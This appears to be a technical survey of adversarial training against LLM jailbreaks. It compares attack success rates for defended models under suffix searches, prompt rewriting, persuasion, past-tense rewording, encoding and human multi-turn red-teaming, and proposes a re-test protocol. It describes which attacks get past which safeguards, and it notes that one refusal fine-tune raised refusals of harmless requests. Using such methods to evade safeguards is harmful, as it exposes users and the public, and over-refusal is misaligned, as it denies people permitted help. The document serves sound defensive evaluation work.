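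The Llama 2 rows, from Sheshadri and colleagues, show that R2D2's resistance to GCG extends beyond the released Mistral-based model. They also scored the attacks with HarmBench's judge, and by that measure R2D2 lowered the attack success rate from 41.7% to 2.8%.

Yu and colleagues compared ReFAT with a more demanding baseline than an unmodified model. Their "Gemma" is also a different model from the one trained with CAT, since they removed features up to layer 28 and CAT's Gemma 2B has only 18 layers.

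### Sampling error in a test of 40 behaviours

Several of these rates are zero, and a zero from a small test allows a fairly high true rate. If an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of all behaviours, the chance of seeing no success in a random sample of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The bound is 7.2% for $n = 40$ and 1.5% for $n = 200$, so R2D2's zero on HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours is much stronger evidence than its zeros in the two 40-behaviour tests. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same bounds.

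The formula also assumes that the behaviours are a random sample of the kind of request that matters. R2D2's zeros do not conflict with its 21% on contextual behaviours, because results from a sample of mostly standard behaviours are weak evidence about contextual ones. A larger sample with the same mix would not fix this.

Differences between methods are less certain than single rates. On Llama 3, CAT's 7.5% and MixAT's 22.5% represent three and nine successful attacks. If the two models were equally robust, a gap at least this large would still appear about 11% of the time. On Zephyr, the released CAT model's 5% and the retrained model's 12.5% represent two and five successful attacks, and a gap that large would appear by chance about 43% of the time.

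Distinguishing a true attack success rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 430 behaviours per model (at 80% power and a 5% significance level), slightly more than HarmBench's 400 text behaviours. Because every model is tested on the same requests, a paired comparison can detect the same difference with fewer. It counts the behaviours on which one model fails and the other does not, which removes the variation between easy and hard requests. Readers can make this comparison if papers publish their results for each behaviour.

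### The same untouched model in different studies

Measurements of unmodified models show how much the test set-up affects the results. Every difference within a column of this table comes from the test.

| Test | Zephyr 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, all 400 behaviours | 69.5% | 32.5% | – |
| HarmBench, 200 standard behaviours | 90.5% | 34.5% | – |
| Xhonneux and colleagues, 40 behaviours | 75% | 42.5% | – |
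| *MIXAT*, 40 behaviours | 85% | – | 47.5% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, StrongREJECT judge | – | 16.8% | 19.7% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, HarmBench judge | – | 41.7% | 59.6% |
| Hu and colleagues, 100 JailbreakBench behaviours | – | – | 39% |

The attack success rate for Llama 3 8B ranges from 19.7% to 59.6% with the same weights. Both figures come from one study and differ only in the judge used to decide whether an attack succeeded. That 40-point gap is larger than the improvement some defences achieve.

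Neither judge is clearly right. Sheshadri and colleagues checked answers by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the successes StrongREJECT reported were false positives. Even their lower rates may therefore be too high. For unmodified models, most of the rates they measured with the HarmBench judge are multiples of 1/96, which suggests they used about 96 requests per attack. Sampling error would then be smaller than in the 40-behaviour studies.

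The studies agree better when they use the same judge and the same type of behaviour. On Llama 2, for example, HarmBench's attack success rate of 34.5% on standard behaviours is compatible with the 42.5% that Xhonneux's team found on 40 such behaviours.

Model version and numerical precision also differ between experiments. "Mistral 7B" means version 0.2 of the instruction-tuned model in HarmBench and version 0.1 in the CAT and MixAT experiments. *MIXAT* normally loads models in 4-bit precision, which can lower the measured attack success rate. Against one CAT-trained Zephyr model, GCG succeeded on 12.5% of behaviours at 4-bit precision and 25% at full precision. The difference is only five behaviours, but a developer who deploys at full precision should also test at full precision.

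Readers cannot rank the methods by comparing the "After" columns. LAT's 0.9% on Llama 3 is lower than DAT's 8%, ReFAT's 13.3% and MixAT's 22.5%, but it was measured with a judge under which even the unmodified model's rate was only 19.7%, and the retrained LAT model in the MixAT study did worse than CAT. Dividing each rate by its own baseline doesn't fix this, because a stricter judge might remove a different share of successes before training than after. Only methods that one team tested with one set-up are directly comparable, and even then the team may have tuned its own method more carefully than the others.

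### Three measurements of the released R2D2 model

Published success rates for PAIR against R2D2 disagree, even though they are for the same released model, so differences between base models or training runs can't explain the disagreement. PAIR rewrites requests instead of adding a suffix, but this case shows how much a published rate can depend on the set-up.

| Test | R2D2 | Zephyr 7B | Zephyr 7B + CAT |
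|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, all 400 behaviours | 48.0% | 58.8% | – |
| HarmBench, 200 standard behaviours | 57.5% | 70.0% | – |
| Xhonneux and colleagues, 40 behaviours | 60% (40% in the text) | 87.5% | 10% |
| *MIXAT*, 40 HarmBench behaviours | 7.5% | 97.5% | 42.5% |
| *MIXAT*, 40 harmful XSTest prompts | 87.5% | 90% | 0% |

R2D2 was far less robust than the CAT model in the CAT paper, but far more robust in the MixAT paper's main test.

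The choice of behaviours explains the gap between HarmBench's 48.0% and the 60% in the CAT paper's table. HarmBench's figure includes copyright behaviours, on which PAIR rarely succeeds. Its figure for standard behaviours is 57.5%, which is close to 60%. The CAT paper's text gives 40%, which is probably a slip, perhaps the share of behaviours on which the attack failed. That leaves the 7.5%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. If PAIR's true rate were 57.5%, three or fewer successes in 40 independent trials would happen less than once in a billion tests.

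All three papers score the final answers with HarmBench's classifier, so the final judge is an unlikely cause of the differences in their results. PAIR also uses a judge inside its loop to decide whether an attempt has worked. HarmBench used the open model Mixtral for this to save money, while the MixAT study used GPT-4o and required the top score of 10. A different inner judge can make the attack stop at a different prompt.

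HarmBench and the MixAT study both used Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker model that writes the prompts. The MixAT study's version of the attack broke the unmodified Zephyr on 97.5% of behaviours, more than HarmBench's version did, so it was not generally weak. Something specific to R2D2 must have made the difference.

The chat template is a plausible cause because R2D2 behaves so differently with and without it, and small changes in phrasing can turn the model's refusals on or off. But a template that made the model refuse everything would also have protected it on the XSTest prompts, where PAIR succeeded on 87.5%. If the template is responsible, its effect must depend on the wording of HarmBench's requests, which resemble R2D2's training data.

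Loading the model in 4-bit form might explain a difference of a few percentage points in attack success rate. For the CAT-trained model in the precision test, PAIR's success rate was 65% in 4-bit form and 75% at full precision. Results can vary much more between attack runs. Three runs of PAIR on the released CAT model, with the same code and behaviours, gave 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%. That spread makes the CAT column unreliable, though it is smaller than the 50-point gap for R2D2.

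The published details are not enough to identify the cause. One check that takes little compute would be to save the successful PAIR prompts from one set-up and replay them on R2D2 under each template and precision. If most of them still worked, that would rule out the template and precision, and the search itself would be the next thing to examine.

### Models without a comparable test

The 2026 results above cover new methods and judges, but the models are Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, both released in 2024. The largest adversarially trained model in this section's tables has 32 billion parameters. Xhonneux and colleagues left testing CAT at 70 billion parameters for future work because they lacked the compute.

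All the trained models in these tables are also dense models, which use all their parameters to process each token, rather than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. HarmBench included one mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral, but the only suffix attack it ran on Mixtral was transferred GCG, which succeeded on 62.5% of behaviours.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, are also missing. GCG's usual target is a compliant opening, and it's unclear what the target should be when the visible answer comes after thousands of other tokens. A low GCG rate on such a model could simply mean the attack targeted the wrong part of the output.

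Outside researchers cannot run direct GCG on closed models because they do not have the weights. In HarmBench, transferred suffixes succeeded on 22.0% of behaviours for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 2.7% for Claude 2. Neither figure is comparable with a direct GCG rate on an open model. Anthropic's interface also included filters that the researchers could not switch off, so the Claude figure reflects the model and its filters together.

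For a model outside the tested range, the most useful comparison is between the trained version and the developer's starting model, both attacked with the same code, behaviours, template, precision and judge. Testing a released model, such as Zephyr with CAT, in the same way would show how far the developer's set-up departs from published ones.

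## Attacking the finished model again

A low GCG success rate shows only that one time-limited search rarely found a working suffix. Other searches may find more, so anyone who wants to rely on the number should attack the finished model again and try to break the defence. Even a thorough attempt can't prove robustness, because the defender has to show that no attack works, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out.

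The suffixes have to be newly generated, because tests with stored ones badly understated GCG's success against Lan and colleagues' R2D2 checkpoints. The search also has to target the exact weights that users will get, because later training can undo robustness. In *Risk Under Pressure*, a ten-round GCG search broke the open model Tulu 3 8B on 31% of behaviours after supervised fine-tuning and on 54% after two further training stages.

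### How a defence can mislead the search

GCG uses the gradient to guess which token swaps are worth testing. If a swap replaces a token with embedding $e$ by one with embedding $e'$, the estimated change in the loss is

$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx \nabla_e \mathcal{L} \cdot (e' - e)$$

The estimate is good only if the gradient stays about the same between the two embeddings. If training makes the loss very uneven between them, the shortlist may be little better than a random one, even though swaps that lower the loss still exist. GCG then fails and the model looks robust, a problem called gradient masking.

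Adversarial training can cause masking by accident. A model can lower its training loss by becoming harder to attack in general or by making only the training attack fail, and the second is easier when that attack is short and weak. Athalye and colleagues describe an image classifier that turned each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones, which ruled out ordinary gradient steps. Its developers trained it against a seven-step attack of their own design and reported 80% accuracy under that attack. A better attack reduced accuracy to 30%, below the roughly 50% that ordinary adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

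R2D2 resembles this case in that Mazeika and colleagues trained it against a short search over discrete inputs, then tested it with a longer version of the same search. It differs in adding nothing that blocks gradients, so any masking would have to come from the learned weights.

Seven of the nine image defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, relied on masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially. Mądry and colleagues' method was one of the other two, which held up, and this is some evidence for adversarial training with a strong inner attack.

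### Signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs for image classifiers. The right-hand column suggests counterparts for chat models.

| Image classifier | Chat model |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | Short GCG searches succeed more often than long ones |
| Attacks without gradients beat attacks with them | Suffixes optimised on another model beat suffixes optimised on this one |
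| Attacks with no size limit fall short of 100% | Unlimited changes to the embeddings fail to force the harmful answer |
| Random sampling finds attacks that gradients miss | Random suffixes work where GCG fails |
| Allowing larger changes does not raise success | Longer suffixes do not raise success |

HarmBench's figures for R2D2 are mixed on these tests. Direct GCG succeeded on 5.5% of behaviours and suffixes optimised on other models never worked, as one would expect if the gradients are useful. But plain requests succeeded on 14.2%. An attacker can always leave the suffix empty, so a search that does worse than no suffix is far from optimal. For the CAT models, the unlimited embedding attack by Xhonneux and colleagues always reached the harmful answer, which rules out the most obvious kind of masking but doesn't show that the gradients rank token swaps well.

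These signs are harder to read in text than in images. An attacker with no limit on changes to an image can replace it with another, so a success rate below 100% means the attack is broken. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that automated text attacks usually fall well short of 100% even on undefended models. A low rate could therefore come from masking or just from the usual weakness of the search. Running the same attack on the model before adversarial training helps to show which.

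Passing all five tests doesn't rule out masking either. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as conclusive, although it doesn't cover every case of masking.

### A protocol for the re-test

1. Attack the model from before adversarial training, to check that the search works with this code, template and judge.
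2. Generate new suffixes against the final weights, at the numerical precision that users will get.
3. Double the number of search rounds until a doubling breaks almost no new behaviours. Score the suffixes at several points during the search, because GCG can lose ground as well as gain it.
4. Repeat the search with a different objective and with random swaps. Try the finished tokens before the request as well as after it.
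5. Sample many answers to each attacked prompt, and the same number to each plain request.
6. Report success for every combination of search length and number of answers, along with the share of behaviours that at least one variant broke.

The third step needs a stopping rule. If 180 behaviours are still unbroken and doubling the attack's length breaks none of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of such behaviours it would break is about 1.7%. Published tests vary widely in how long they run the attack. The classifier experiments in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* use ten rounds of GCG, compared with the usual 500. Their random baseline replaces the whole ten-token suffix 500 times. Ten rounds of GCG with 128 swaps each take 1,280 model runs just to test the swaps, so a fair comparison would give the random search more attempts.

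A plateau shows only that one search has stopped finding more successful attacks. When *Risk Under Pressure* replayed suffixes from a small Qwen model on the larger Qwen3 8B, the success rate rose quickly and then levelled off at 15%. More rounds on the small model didn't help, but a search using the larger model's own weights might still find more.

### Longer searches and repeated answers

In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) varied the search length and the number of answers separately. They attacked four models with GCG on 100 HarmBench behaviours and counted an attack as successful if the StrongREJECT judge flagged at least one answer. The models included a "deeply aligned" Llama 2, trained to return to refusing even after it has begun to comply, and Llama 3 with the circuit-breaker defence.

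| Model | 5 rounds, 1 answer | 5 rounds, 50 answers | 250 rounds, 1 answer | 250 rounds, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11% | 44% | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 46% | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 1% | 7% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 0% | 4% | 4% | 52% |

Results for the deeply aligned model best show why both settings should be varied together. A longer search with one answer per prompt and a short search with 50 each break 4% of behaviours, but a longer search with 50 answers breaks 52%. The number of answers also changes how models rank. After 250 rounds, Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 when each prompt gets one answer, but less safe when it gets 50.

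There is little reason to leave out extra answers, because sampling them adds little compute. Beyer and colleagues estimate that one GCG round takes as many operations as sampling 92 answers, so 50 answers add about half a round to a 250-round search.

However, they need a control. With no suffix, 50 answers were enough to break Llama 3.1 on 46% of behaviours, the same rate as with five rounds of GCG. Much of the final 79% therefore reflects how often the model complies by chance. The judge's errors also accumulate. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, a model that never complies would still appear broken on about 39% of behaviours after 50 answers. Someone therefore has to read the flagged answers before the rate can be relied on.

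Hu and colleagues also scored several answers per attacked prompt, and the cheaper training methods still kept attack success low when models had more than one chance to fail. GCG succeeded against Llama 3 8B on only 4% of behaviours after CAT, 9% after LAT and 4% after MixAT with GCG samples. Repeated sampling of plain requests broke the original model on 33% of behaviours and these trained models on at most 1%. On Qwen2.5 14B, CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 92% to 9%. However, the tests used ordinary GCG, with the usual compliant opening as its target.

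### Changing what the attacker aims for

That target matters because R2D2 and CAT train the model to make such openings improbable, which may leave other routes to a harmful answer open. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, kept GCG's search but changed its objective. Instead of aiming for a fixed opening, their version rewards any answer that a judge finds harmful. They tested it on HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours:

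| Model | Fixed opening | Any harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 7B | 86% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 2% | 23% |

The abstract gives a 50% attack success rate against circuit breakers, but that figure covers only behaviours on which the new objective had already broken the undefended Llama 3. Over all 200 behaviours, the rate was 23%.

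Each round with the new objective takes longer, so extra compute could explain part of the gain. It probably doesn't explain most of it, because on Llama 3 the new objective also did better than ordinary GCG at most of the running times compared when both had equal time. HarmBench's judge both guided the search and scored the result, which is a bigger concern because the search could favor answers that the judge wrongly counts as harmful. Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problem in randomly chosen examples, but a re-test should score the answers with a second judge.

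In one ablation on Llama 3, random swaps selected with the new objective beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. A defence that only masks gradients would therefore offer limited protection, because a search can do well without gradients if it has a better way of choosing between candidates.

No single objective works best against every model. Beyer and colleagues tried one that has no target answer and instead makes the model's first token as unpredictable as possible. After 250 rounds and 50 answers, it did slightly better than the usual objective on Llama 3.1 (84% against 79%) but worse against circuit breakers (7% against 11%). None of these experiments included R2D2 or CAT. The most informative missing test would be to run the changed objective on their released weights, which would show how much of their resistance is specific to the opening they were trained against.

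### Moving the tokens

R2D2's training attacks always put the optimised tokens after the request. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) tested whether position matters on five chat models with no added defence. They optimised tokens placed either before or after 100 harmful requests, then tried the finished tokens in both positions.

Trying tokens optimised as a suffix before the request as well as after it raised success by at most six percentage points. Trying tokens optimised as a prefix in both positions raised success from 83% to 99% on Vicuna, from 71% to 80% on Mistral, and by five points or less on the other three models. Some of these gains come from having a second attempt. Optimising tokens as a prefix instead of a suffix made a larger difference on Qwen2.5 7B, raising success from 45% to 60% of requests, but it did much worse than suffix optimisation on Mistral.

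Position mattered most when the researchers transferred attacks between models. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 broke Vicuna on 24% of requests in their original position and on 73% when success in either position counted. A transfer test that tries only one position can miss most of the successful attacks. The effect on adversarially trained models could be larger or smaller, but testing the second position requires generating only one more answer per prompt.

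### Published defences under adaptive attack

The steps above apply to any model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies how a particular defence works and designs the attack around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, including 100% of the time against circuit breakers on HarmBench.

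The 100% came from a language model that wrote readable prompts rather than suffixes, so the 11% and 23% above are better estimates of how often suffixes alone defeat circuit breakers. Nasr and colleagues also found that automated attacks miss some weaknesses. On a selected set of cases, their search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a red-teaming competition collectively succeeded every time.

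Neither R2D2 nor CAT was among the 12 defences. Nasr and colleagues view adversarial training more favourably when it optimises attacks during training, as both methods do. They say this approach has given meaningful robustness, but only against the kinds of attack used in training.

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) reported in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* that an adaptive attack on R2D2 succeeded on all 50 requests they tested, with GPT-4 as the judge. The 5.5% success rate under GCG is therefore not an upper limit on the model's vulnerability.

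### Does it help to make attacks expensive?

Defenders can argue that a defence is useful if it makes attacks take a lot of effort, even when a determined attacker eventually succeeds. *Risk Under Pressure* takes this view and borrows the idea of a work factor, the effort needed to break a system, from computer security. It measures the average computation per behaviour that an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of 200 behaviours. The table gives this in trillions of arithmetic operations, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

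| Model | GCG | PAIR | Jailbreak templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 174 (81%) | 34 (97%) | 13 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |

GCG needs 20 times as much computation against the largest model as against the smallest, and it also succeeds less often. Success rates stay similar across model sizes only for PAIR and the templates. Most of the twentyfold increase comes from running a bigger model. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each round takes about 15 times as much computation, and the attacker needs only about a third more rounds. The defender also needs about 15 times as much computation for every harmless answer.

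The full curve can also reverse a conclusion drawn from a single budget. Under PAIR, a safety-trained version of Qwen3 4B was easier to break than the original at low budgets and harder at high ones. Under GCG, the safety-trained version was easier to break at every budget, and the attack's final success rate was 67% on it and 36% on the original.

Athalye and colleagues reject computing time as a measure of robustness, arguing that a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues similarly discount any defence that a GPU cluster can break within a day. Both groups are asking whether a weakness exists. A company deciding what to deploy also has to consider whether anyone will bother to exploit the weakness, and the computing time an attack needs can affect that.

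Making attacks more demanding matters most when the company hosts the model itself and attackers have limited budgets. The company can cap the number of requests, watch for repeated attempts and close accounts, so an attack that needs thousands of queries may not be worthwhile. Even then, the model's security depends on the successful attack that needs the least computation. Making GCG more demanding does little if templates break the same model with a seventeenth of the computation.

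The argument fails when the weights are open and the attacker is patient. Nobody can limit or observe a search on the attacker's own computer, and a suffix that works once can be reused and shared for almost nothing. At HarmBench's speed, a GCG search ten times the usual length takes about 3.3 hours on one A100 and costs $5 at the GPU price implied by MixAT's estimates.

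## What low suffix attack success does not show

A model that withstands GCG is not necessarily safe from other jailbreaks. People might expect it to be, because GCG uses the model's weights, which most attackers of a hosted model lack, and often beats other attacks on models with ordinary safety training. Mazeika and colleagues chose it for R2D2's training because they found it the most effective attack on robust models such as Llama 2. On HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours, GCG succeeded against Llama 2 7B 34.5% of the time, and no attack outside the GCG family got above 17%.

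Attacks differ in the prompts they can produce as well as in strength. GCG only adds tokens to the request, whereas PAIR rewrites it. Access to the model's weights helps GCG search suffixes more thoroughly, but GCG still never rewords the request. Even a proof that no suffix works would not show that the model resists PAIR's prompts.

### R2D2 under other kinds of attack

HarmBench's results for R2D2 are the clearest test of the inference. The table gives attack success rates on standard behaviours for R2D2, Llama 2 7B and Zephyr, which shares R2D2's base model but had no adversarial training.

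| Attack | How it produces prompts | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Adds tokens found by search | 90.5% | 0% | 34.5% |
| AutoPrompt | Adds tokens found by search | 79.5% | 0% | 17.0% |
| Human jailbreaks | Puts the request into handwritten templates | 83.4% | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves handwritten templates | 97.5% | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| PAP | Rewords the request with persuasion techniques | 31.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |
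| Stochastic few-shot | Has a second model write prompts, with earlier ones as examples | 77.0% | 47.0% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | Has a second model rewrite the prompt after each failure | 70.0% | 57.5% | 7.5% |
| TAP | Extends PAIR with branching and pruning | 83.0% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

R2D2's training stopped GCG completely and AutoDAN almost completely, but it lowered TAP's success rate by only 6.5 points. With 200 behaviours per model, a drop at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the training had no effect. PAIR's success rate fell by 12.5 points, which is probably a real effect, but PAIR still succeeds on more than half of the behaviours.

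A model's GCG rate can be a misleading measure of its safety. R2D2 fails far less often than Llama 2 under GCG, but 14 times as often under TAP.

Whether R2D2 refuses depends largely on whether the attack keeps the wording of the original request. It usually refuses GCG, AutoDAN and the human templates, which all leave that wording intact somewhere in the prompt, but usually complies with PAIR and TAP, which replace it. New wording isn't always enough, though. Prompts that a second model wrote without any feedback worked on 79.3% of behaviours against Zephyr but only 1.6% against R2D2. The attacker doesn't need feedback from R2D2 itself, because prompts that TAP had optimised on another model still succeeded against R2D2 66.8% of the time, although transferred GCG suffixes never succeeded.

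An average over all attacks hides how much R2D2's robustness depends on the type of attack. Its average attack success rate across HarmBench's 16 methods and all 400 behaviours is 18.9%, but the rate is 2.7% for the seven token searches and 31.4% for the other nine methods, which include plain requests. Llama 2 7B shows the opposite pattern, with 13.8% for the token searches and 4.2% for the rest. A benchmark with more suffix attacks would therefore give R2D2 a lower average without any change in the model.

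### Worst-case attack success

An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the worst-case ASR is more informative than an average. It depends on which behaviours each attack breaks, as well as how many. Suppose three attacks each break two out of ten behaviours on two models:

| Attack | Behaviours broken on model A | Behaviours broken on model B |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix search | 3, 7 | 3, 7 |
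| Rewriting by another model | 3, 7 | 1, 9 |
| Persuasion | 3, 7 | 4, 6 |
| Success rate of each attack | 20% | 20% |
| Worst-case ASR | 20% | 60% |

Every separate rate is the same, yet model B is three times as vulnerable to someone who tries all three attacks. In general, with $\mathrm{ASR}_a$ for the success rate of attack $a$ on the same behaviours,

$$\max_a \mathrm{ASR}_a \;\le\; \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{worst}} \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_a \mathrm{ASR}_a\Big)$$

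The lower limit applies when the attacks overlap as much as possible, and the upper limit when they don't overlap at all.

*MIXAT* reports the worst case for several versions of Zephyr on 40 behaviours. The column for retrained CAT comes from the public code.

| Attack | R2D2 | CAT, released | CAT, retrained | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 0% | 5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
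| AutoDAN | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 7.5% | 42.5% | 55% | 0% |
| TAP | 15% | 42.5% | 27.5% | 0% |
| PAP | 65% | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| Human jailbreaks | 45% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Worst case | 77.5% | 70% | 67.5% | 15% |

R2D2 has the lowest GCG rate but the highest worst-case rate, which is the share of behaviours that at least one attack breaks. The worst-case rate is 67.5% for the retrained CAT model and 15% for MixAT, although the two have the same GCG rate. MixAT's 15% is six behaviours. GCG broke five and the human jailbreaks broke two, so they had one in common.

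R2D2's rates under PAIR and TAP are much lower here than in HarmBench, and nobody has explained why. Its worst case doesn't depend on those rates, because PAP alone broke 65% of behaviours. That is higher than PAP's 20.7% in HarmBench, probably because HarmBench averages over several prompts per behaviour, whereas here one successful prompt seems to have been enough to count a behaviour as broken.

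The worst-case success rate also varies a lot between runs when a model is only moderately robust. Three runs of the automated attacks gave 70%, 40% and 55% on the released CAT model, and 12.5%, 17.5% and 15% on MixAT. A larger test on 240 behaviours omitted GCG and the human jailbreaks to save compute. Its worst-case rates were 56.2% for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT, although none of its attacks had succeeded against MixAT on the original 40 behaviours. The 6.7% is just below 7.2%, the upper bound on the true rate when no attack succeeds on 40 behaviours.

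Testing with more attacks, more runs or more answers per prompt can raise the worst-case attack success rate but never lower it. Apart from errors by the judge, a published rate is therefore a lower bound on the model's vulnerability, and models should be compared using the same attacks and the same number of attempts.

### A new attack changes the ranking

MixAT had by far the best worst-case result in its own study. Hu and colleagues then tested it with Inpainting, the attack that uses a diffusion model to write prompts. The table shows their results on Llama 3 8B, with MixAT also trained on GCG samples. They didn't publish a worst case without Inpainting, so the table gives a range for it, calculated by applying the formula above to the results for GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N and repeated plain requests.

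| Training | GCG | Worst case without Inpainting | Inpainting | Worst case with Inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 4% | 13–17% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15–25% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG samples | 4% | 4–10% | 77% | 77% |
| DAT | 8% | 8–18% | 32% | 36% |

MixAT probably ranks first and DAT second if the Inpainting attack is excluded, but including it puts DAT far ahead. MixAT's worst-case attack success rate is then more than twice DAT's. On Qwen2.5 14B, the worst-case rate was 93% for CAT, 75% for MixAT with GCG samples and 18% for DAT.

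The same kind of MixAT model, based on Llama 3, had a 15% attack success rate in the MixAT study. The two studies used different behaviours, judges and numbers of answers, but those differences can't explain much of the rise to 77%, since the four other attacks together succeeded on at most 10% of behaviours.

DAT's lead has a similar weakness, since its training prompts also came from inpainting. Another attack that neither method anticipated could do to DAT what Inpainting did to MixAT. The 36% is useful for comparing these models, but it is weak evidence of how DAT would fare against such an attack.

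### Rewording, translation and encoding

Some attacks that get past adversarially trained models require no optimisation. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, a language model rephrased 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with 20 attempts per request. With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate against R2D2 rose from 23% for direct requests to 98% for the past-tense versions. None of the seven other models in the main comparison had a higher past-tense rate, and Llama 3 8B, which had no adversarial training, reached only 27%.

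Under a stricter judge, based on Llama 3 70B, attack success against R2D2 rose from 21% to 56%. The choice of judge matters because a general historical answer may be of little use to an attacker. Retries probably also explain part of the rise, since the past-tense figure allows 20 attempts. On GPT-4o, however, a single past-tense attempt raised success from 1% to 57%.

Questions about the future also worked against R2D2, succeeding 94% of the time with the GPT-4 judge and 65% with the stricter one. The future tense was clearly less effective on most of the other models. R2D2 seems vulnerable to rewording in general, not just to the past tense.

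In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the newer methods LAT and DAT both cut the average harm score on translated requests by more than half, but they did little against requests disguised as code.

Models without adversarial training are also much more vulnerable to some kinds of prompt than to others. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven such models with handwritten attacks. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least partly harmful answers to none of the direct requests and 60% of the encoded or otherwise obscured ones. These figures are provisional, because they have not yet validated the judge that rated the answers against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. Across all seven models, the judge rated only 7.1% of the answers to obscured requests as fully harmful. Even so,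 the gap between direct and obscured requests suggests that a model's refusal rate on one kind of prompt poorly predicts its rate on another.

### Human conversations

All the attacks so far use a single message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced red-teamers, people who look for a model's weaknesses by attacking it, to hold conversations with four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. The defences included LAT and circuit breakers. The study left out R2D2 because R2D2 is trained against one particular attack.

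Up to three people separately tried to elicit each of 240 HarmBench behaviours. Each person had 30 minutes per behaviour and saw only a chat window. A human reviewer and a GPT-4o judge checked each apparent success. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, and counted a behaviour as elicited if any of the six succeeded.

On the three open defences, the human success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than this automated worst case. Automated attacks reportedly had a 0% success rate against the fourth defence, a closed model called Cygnet, but people broke it on 70.4% of behaviours. People broke Cygnet more often than the circuit-breaker model, although Cygnet was more robust to automated attacks.

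This is strong evidence that the automated tests missed something, but not that the attacks succeeded because they used multiple turns. The red-teamers could also change the sampling temperature, and sometimes a second or third person started again from scratch. About 92% of the successful attacks took more than one turn, but nobody tested how many would have worked in a single message.

Later results with better automated attacks on the same defences suggest that many of the weaknesses the human test found don't require a person or a conversation. Hu and colleagues tested LAT and circuit breakers on Llama 3 8B using only automated single-message attacks, and the worst-case attack success rate was 94% for both. Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers with prompts written by a language model.

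### Narrow prompts or a narrow attack

The failures may occur because the training prompts are too narrow, so the model learns to refuse only requests phrased like those in the dataset. Alternatively, the training attack may be too narrow, so the model learns to resist only the changes that this attack makes. Mazeika and colleagues favour the second explanation and suggest training against several diverse attacks. The two explanations are hard to separate because an attack that rewrites requests also adds new prompts to the training.

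The past-tense study is good evidence that the range of prompts used in training affects robustness. Before fine-tuning, past-tense questions succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo on 74% of the test behaviours. The rate fell to 24% when past-tense refusals made up 2% of the fine-tuning data, and to zero when they made up 5%. Refusal of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 6% with the first mix and 22% with the second. The training included no optimised attack, so the wider range of prompts must have caused the improvement.

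R2D2's robustness also varied with the set of requests. In *MIXAT*, TAP succeeded against it on 15% of HarmBench requests and 62.5% of harmful XSTest requests, and PAIR's success rate rose even more. XSTest's requests are phrased differently from R2D2's training data. But the released CAT model was more robust on XSTest than on HarmBench, so unfamiliar phrasing does not always weaken a trained model.

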